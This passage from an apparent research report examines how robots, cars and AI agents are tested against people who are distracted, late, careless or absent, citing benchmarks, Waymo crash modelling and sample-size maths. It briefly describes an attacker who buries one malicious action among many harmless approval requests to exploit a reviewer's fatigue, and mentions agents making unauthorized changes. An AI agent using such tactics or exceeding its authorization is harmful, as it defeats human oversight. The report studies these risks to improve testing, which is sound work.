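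Half of the 30 participants saw the robot's position and planned path through augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the real room, and the other half saw the same information on a phone. The first freeze came just after a remote-controlled car drove across the participant's path, the second as the participant approached an overhead obstacle, and the third as a researcher walked in looking at a phone. At each freeze, the participant answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings.

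At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not clearly help people understand or predict the robot's movements, and made no significant difference on any of the nine questions about the surroundings. Eye tracking showed that people with glasses looked at the map less but gave much of the freed attention to the graphics instead of the room, which may explain these results. An interface can therefore make people more aware of a robot without making them more aware of other hazards.

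The result for the robot's position is less certain than it looks. Qu and colleagues tested three questions of this kind separately, and a difference this large would arise by chance in about 2% of experiments. If they had corrected for running three tests, the result would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, although their combined analysis of all the answers also favored the glasses.

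People can also guess correctly. If a question has *g* as its chance of a correct guess and a share *p* of people answer correctly, then

share who knew = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

If the question about the robot's position had four equally likely answers, about 82% of the people with glasses and 29% of those with phones knew the answer rather than guessing it.

Freeze probes let the researcher stop everything before a hazard reaches anybody. But after the first probe, people know what kind of question to expect and may start watching for the answers. Researchers also cannot freeze a real operation in the middle of a stitch. A person who knows where a robot arm is may still be unable to move out of its way, so a probe cannot replace measuring what people do.

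### Simulated people who never yield

A simulation can include people who never respond. The simplest is a pedestrian who keeps walking at 1.6 m/s whatever the robot does. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) similarly simulated traffic in which the car that causes the danger does not react to the other driver.

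Running the same simulation with people who respond and people who don't shows how much a machine relies on them:

dependence on attention = harm rate without a response − harm rate with a response.

If a robot hits 2 in 1,000 simulated people who step aside and 40 in 1,000 who do not, attentive people would have prevented 38 of those 40 collisions. The hallway robot that Goyal and colleagues tested might do badly on this measure, because people did about three-quarters of the avoiding.

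People who move unpredictably can be harder for a robot to handle than people who never yield, so a simulation should include both. For example, a person who notices a robot late may jump into its path, and a worker may suddenly reach for a falling part. The simulation should also include ordinary pedestrians, or developers may end up with a robot that is safe only because it freezes whenever anyone is near.

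### Simulated users who are late, careless or absent

Developers already test software agents with simulated users, language models that play the person who gave the task. Most of these users are more attentive than real ones. The one in *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) always replies immediately. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) checked 312 of its simulated user's replies and found only four wrong. *RealCLI* (2026) attributes an agent's mistake to the simulator if the simulated user's approval led to it. That rule is sensible for measuring an agent's skill, but it excludes the careless approvals that busy people give.

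A few benchmarks include less attentive users. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests agents with a user who gives the first instruction and is then unavailable. For comparison, it adds a second AI model, Jarvis, which watches the work and asks the user a question when a decision comes up that the user should make. The table gives scores out of 100 for 20 single-agent tasks and 10 multi-agent projects.

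| Model doing the work | Single tasks, user absent | Single tasks, with Jarvis | Projects, user absent | Projects, with Jarvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 52.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 51.6 | no result |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 69.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 52.8 | 75.3 |

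Agents did much better when the user could answer, and Jarvis asked at most one question per task or project on average. The gain depended on which model served as Jarvis. On single tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 24.1 points with GPT-5.6-Sol as Jarvis and 11.4 with a copy of itself. The scores combine safety with the quality of the work, so they don't show whether an agent without a user paused at a dangerous step or guessed.

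*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over 7 to 10 simulated days, with users who were not always available and who differed in how much they wanted an agent to do without asking. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference only 52.4% of the time, and the others did so 39% to 51% of the time. The main scores do not separately measure what agents did when nobody answered.

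*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) simulates a user who keeps working while the assistant prepares its advice, for up to 36 seconds in one simulated world, so the advice may no longer fit when it arrives. This resembles a worker who doesn't stop for a machine, but it doesn't test how an assistant copes when the user answers late.

The YoloFS test described earlier is the closest example of testing for users who approve everything, since its simulated user accepted every request. Turan also simulated an attacker who exploits a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the agent asks about 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests before the malicious one. A reviewer who begins to tire after 25 requests then approves the malicious action 40% of the time. If the agent asks about only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless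 actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

None of these benchmarks compares late, careless and absent users on the same tasks and reports a separate result for each. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. An agent could do the same long job, which includes erasing a database, for four different users. One reads each question and answers within a minute, one answers after two hours, one approves everything immediately and one never replies. The tester would count harmful actions and unnecessary questions, and measure how much of the remaining work the agent finished.

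Each user would reveal a different weakness in the agent. Asking the user who approves everything offers no protection, so the agent has to make a backup or refuse. If the user never replies, the agent needs a fallback action. The user who replies late tests whether the agent notices that an approval is out of date. For example, if the user agrees to delete an unused folder, but another program has started saving files there since the agent asked, the agent should ask again.

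Test results would depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, and approved about equally of an agent that delivered them and one that supplied only prompts for making them. Such a user approves too readily without being designed to. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that how often agents make unauthorized changes depends partly on the simulated user, and recommends using the same one for every agent in a comparison. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user with real people and kept everything else the same, which is a good way to find out how much the simulation distorts the results.

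People are also needed to judge the results. In a study by Oh and colleagues, 30 people read records of an agent's work over a week. Their trust in the agent fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when it stopped respecting the user's wishes about how much it should do alone, even though its work was correct. AI judges were relatively tolerant of the same fault.

### A driver whose eyes are always on the danger

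Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to simulate 16 conflicts in which another road user did something unexpected and a Waymo car had to respond urgently. They then replaced the car's response with NIEON's.

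The Waymo car prevented 12 of the 16 crashes. The model driver prevented 10, made 5 less severe and did not improve the last one. The car removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model driver removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the car. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real driver is always as attentive as the model driver. The comparison suggests that the car responds to someone else's mistake at least as well as a person who is paying attention.

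Comparing the car with a model driver cannot show whether an attentive person would have avoided the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the model driver starts with the speed and position the car had before the conflict. If the car was going too fast past a school, the model driver starts at that same speed.

This limitation matters for a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said its modeling showed that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But when NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, it noted that the crash happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other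 children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that the regulator would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which concerns its speed before the child appeared.

A rough calculation shows how much that speed matters. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car's braking reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, so over the same distance the car could have stopped in time from just under 16 mph (√253 ≈ 15.9). The model driver's braking reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93, so an attentive human would have stopped in time if the surroundings had made them slow to about 9.6 mph (√93).

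Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a model that can also represent how a careful driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to match human behavior when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third situation, in which a car fails to yield at an intersection. None of these situations involves a pedestrian, so the tests do not show how well the model predicts a careful driver's speed outside a school.

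### A test plan for the assembly bench

A factory could combine these methods to test the arm that delivers parts to the worker's tray. The plan pairs each of three kinds of response with each of two kinds of event. In a safe event, the arm makes an ordinary delivery while the worker's hand is well clear. In a hazardous event, the hand is in the arm's path, either because the worker reaches for a rolling connector or because the tester deliberately sends the arm the wrong way.

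| Who is at the bench | What safe events measure | What hazardous events measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive worker, watching the arm | Unnecessary stops and chimes | Contacts when the worker can dodge |
| Absorbed worker, fitting connectors | Unnecessary stops and chimes, and lost work | Contacts when the worker may dodge late or not at all |
| Dummy hand that never responds | Unnecessary stops for a hand that is clear | Contacts and their force when nobody dodges |

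To measure harm, the tester records each contact, its force and pressure, and every time the arm comes closer than the protective separation distance. Breaches of that distance are more common than contacts, so the tester can find problems sooner by recording them. The tester also counts nuisance interventions per 100 safe deliveries. To measure how much the arm disrupts the worker's own task, the tester compares how many connectors the worker fits per hour, and how many are fitted badly, with the arm on and with it switched off.

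All three measures are necessary because a designer can easily improve one while making another worse. An arm that stops whenever the worker moves would rarely touch anyone but would also deliver few parts.

The most informative comparison is between the three rows for hazardous events. With the dodging rates assumed earlier, 1,000 dangerous movements by an unprotected arm would lead to 10 contacts with an attentive worker, 500 with an absorbed worker and 1,000 with the dummy. An arm whose safety doesn't depend on the worker's attention should make contact about equally often in all three rows.

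The hazardous events have to be rare and come at random times, or the absorbed workers will start to watch for them. The tester should analyze each worker's first event separately, since only that one is a real surprise. The test would also be worth repeating after six months, when the workers have become used to the arm.

### How many trials are enough?

If the arm passes 300 hazardous trials without a contact, the factory still knows surprisingly little. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

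*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 300 trials, this is about 1%. If the trials had been ordinary deliveries, an arm that makes 720 deliveries a shift could still touch the worker about seven times a shift.

| Deliveries without a contact | Highest compatible contact rate | Contacts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7 per shift |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 1.4 shifts |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 139 shifts |

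A dangerous arm would probably pass a test of 300 ordinary deliveries. In the earlier example, an absorbed worker is hit once in 2,000 deliveries, so there is an 86% chance that nobody is hit in 300. Small samples limit SD-202 too. It allows at most eight checks of whether the car reacts earlier for a driver who looks away, and eight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The checks are better at catching a false claim in the manufacturer's dossier than at measuring reliability.

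Provoking hazards deliberately makes each trial more informative, because

contacts per delivery = hazards per delivery × contacts per hazard.

If hazards arise once in 1,000 deliveries, and the arm handles 300 provoked hazards without a contact, the contact rate is at most about 1 in 100,000 deliveries. Testing this with ordinary deliveries would take 300,000 deliveries, or 417 shifts. Provoking hazards works as a shortcut only if the factory knows how often hazards arise and has thought of all the important ones.

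The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials with the same person usually aren't. If each worker does *m* trials and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same worker, then

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Ten workers who do 30 trials each provide 300 trials, but with a ρ of 0.1 these provide only as much information as 77 independent trials. The bound therefore rises from 1% to about 3.8%. If only each worker's first surprise counts, 300 trials require 300 workers. The dummy can do many more trials, so it should supply most of the evidence about harm.

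Detecting damage to the worker's task takes fewer people, unless the damage is small. The factory needs about 8(*s*/δ)² workers, where *s* is the standard deviation of the change in output across workers and δ is the average change it wants an 80% chance of detecting. If *s* is 15 connectors an hour, detecting an average loss of 10 an hour takes 18 workers, and detecting a loss of 5 takes 72.

### Is it fair to put distracted people at risk?

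The most informative people to test are also the least able to protect themselves. They cannot give fully informed consent, because telling them exactly what will happen would make them watch for it and spoil the test. A common compromise is to tell participants that something unexpected but harmless may happen, let them stop at any time, and explain everything afterward.

The hazard then has to be harmless, even to someone who does nothing. Qu and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from participants, and one of their hazards was only a toy car. At the bench, the tester can run the dummy trials first and let people take part only if every contact stays well below the force limits. For the surprise trials, a light, padded copy of the arm could replace the real one. An observer with a stop button is also useful, but the test should not depend on the observer reacting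 in time. Testers should try a chess robot on artificial fingers before any child plays against it.

Workers may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks them to take part in a test, so someone other than their manager should recruit them. The factory should see only group results, because missing a surprise shows only that a worker was concentrating on the job.

If a factory tests its robot arm only with attentive people, absorbed workers will still meet the same hazards later, with the real arm and without having agreed to a test. This is a reason to include distracted workers who consent, though one could object that no experiment justifies startling people who are trying to work. Bystanders on public roads and in corridors cannot agree beforehand, so tests there should start with dummies and simulations, then move to slow speeds with trained staff playing the distracted people.
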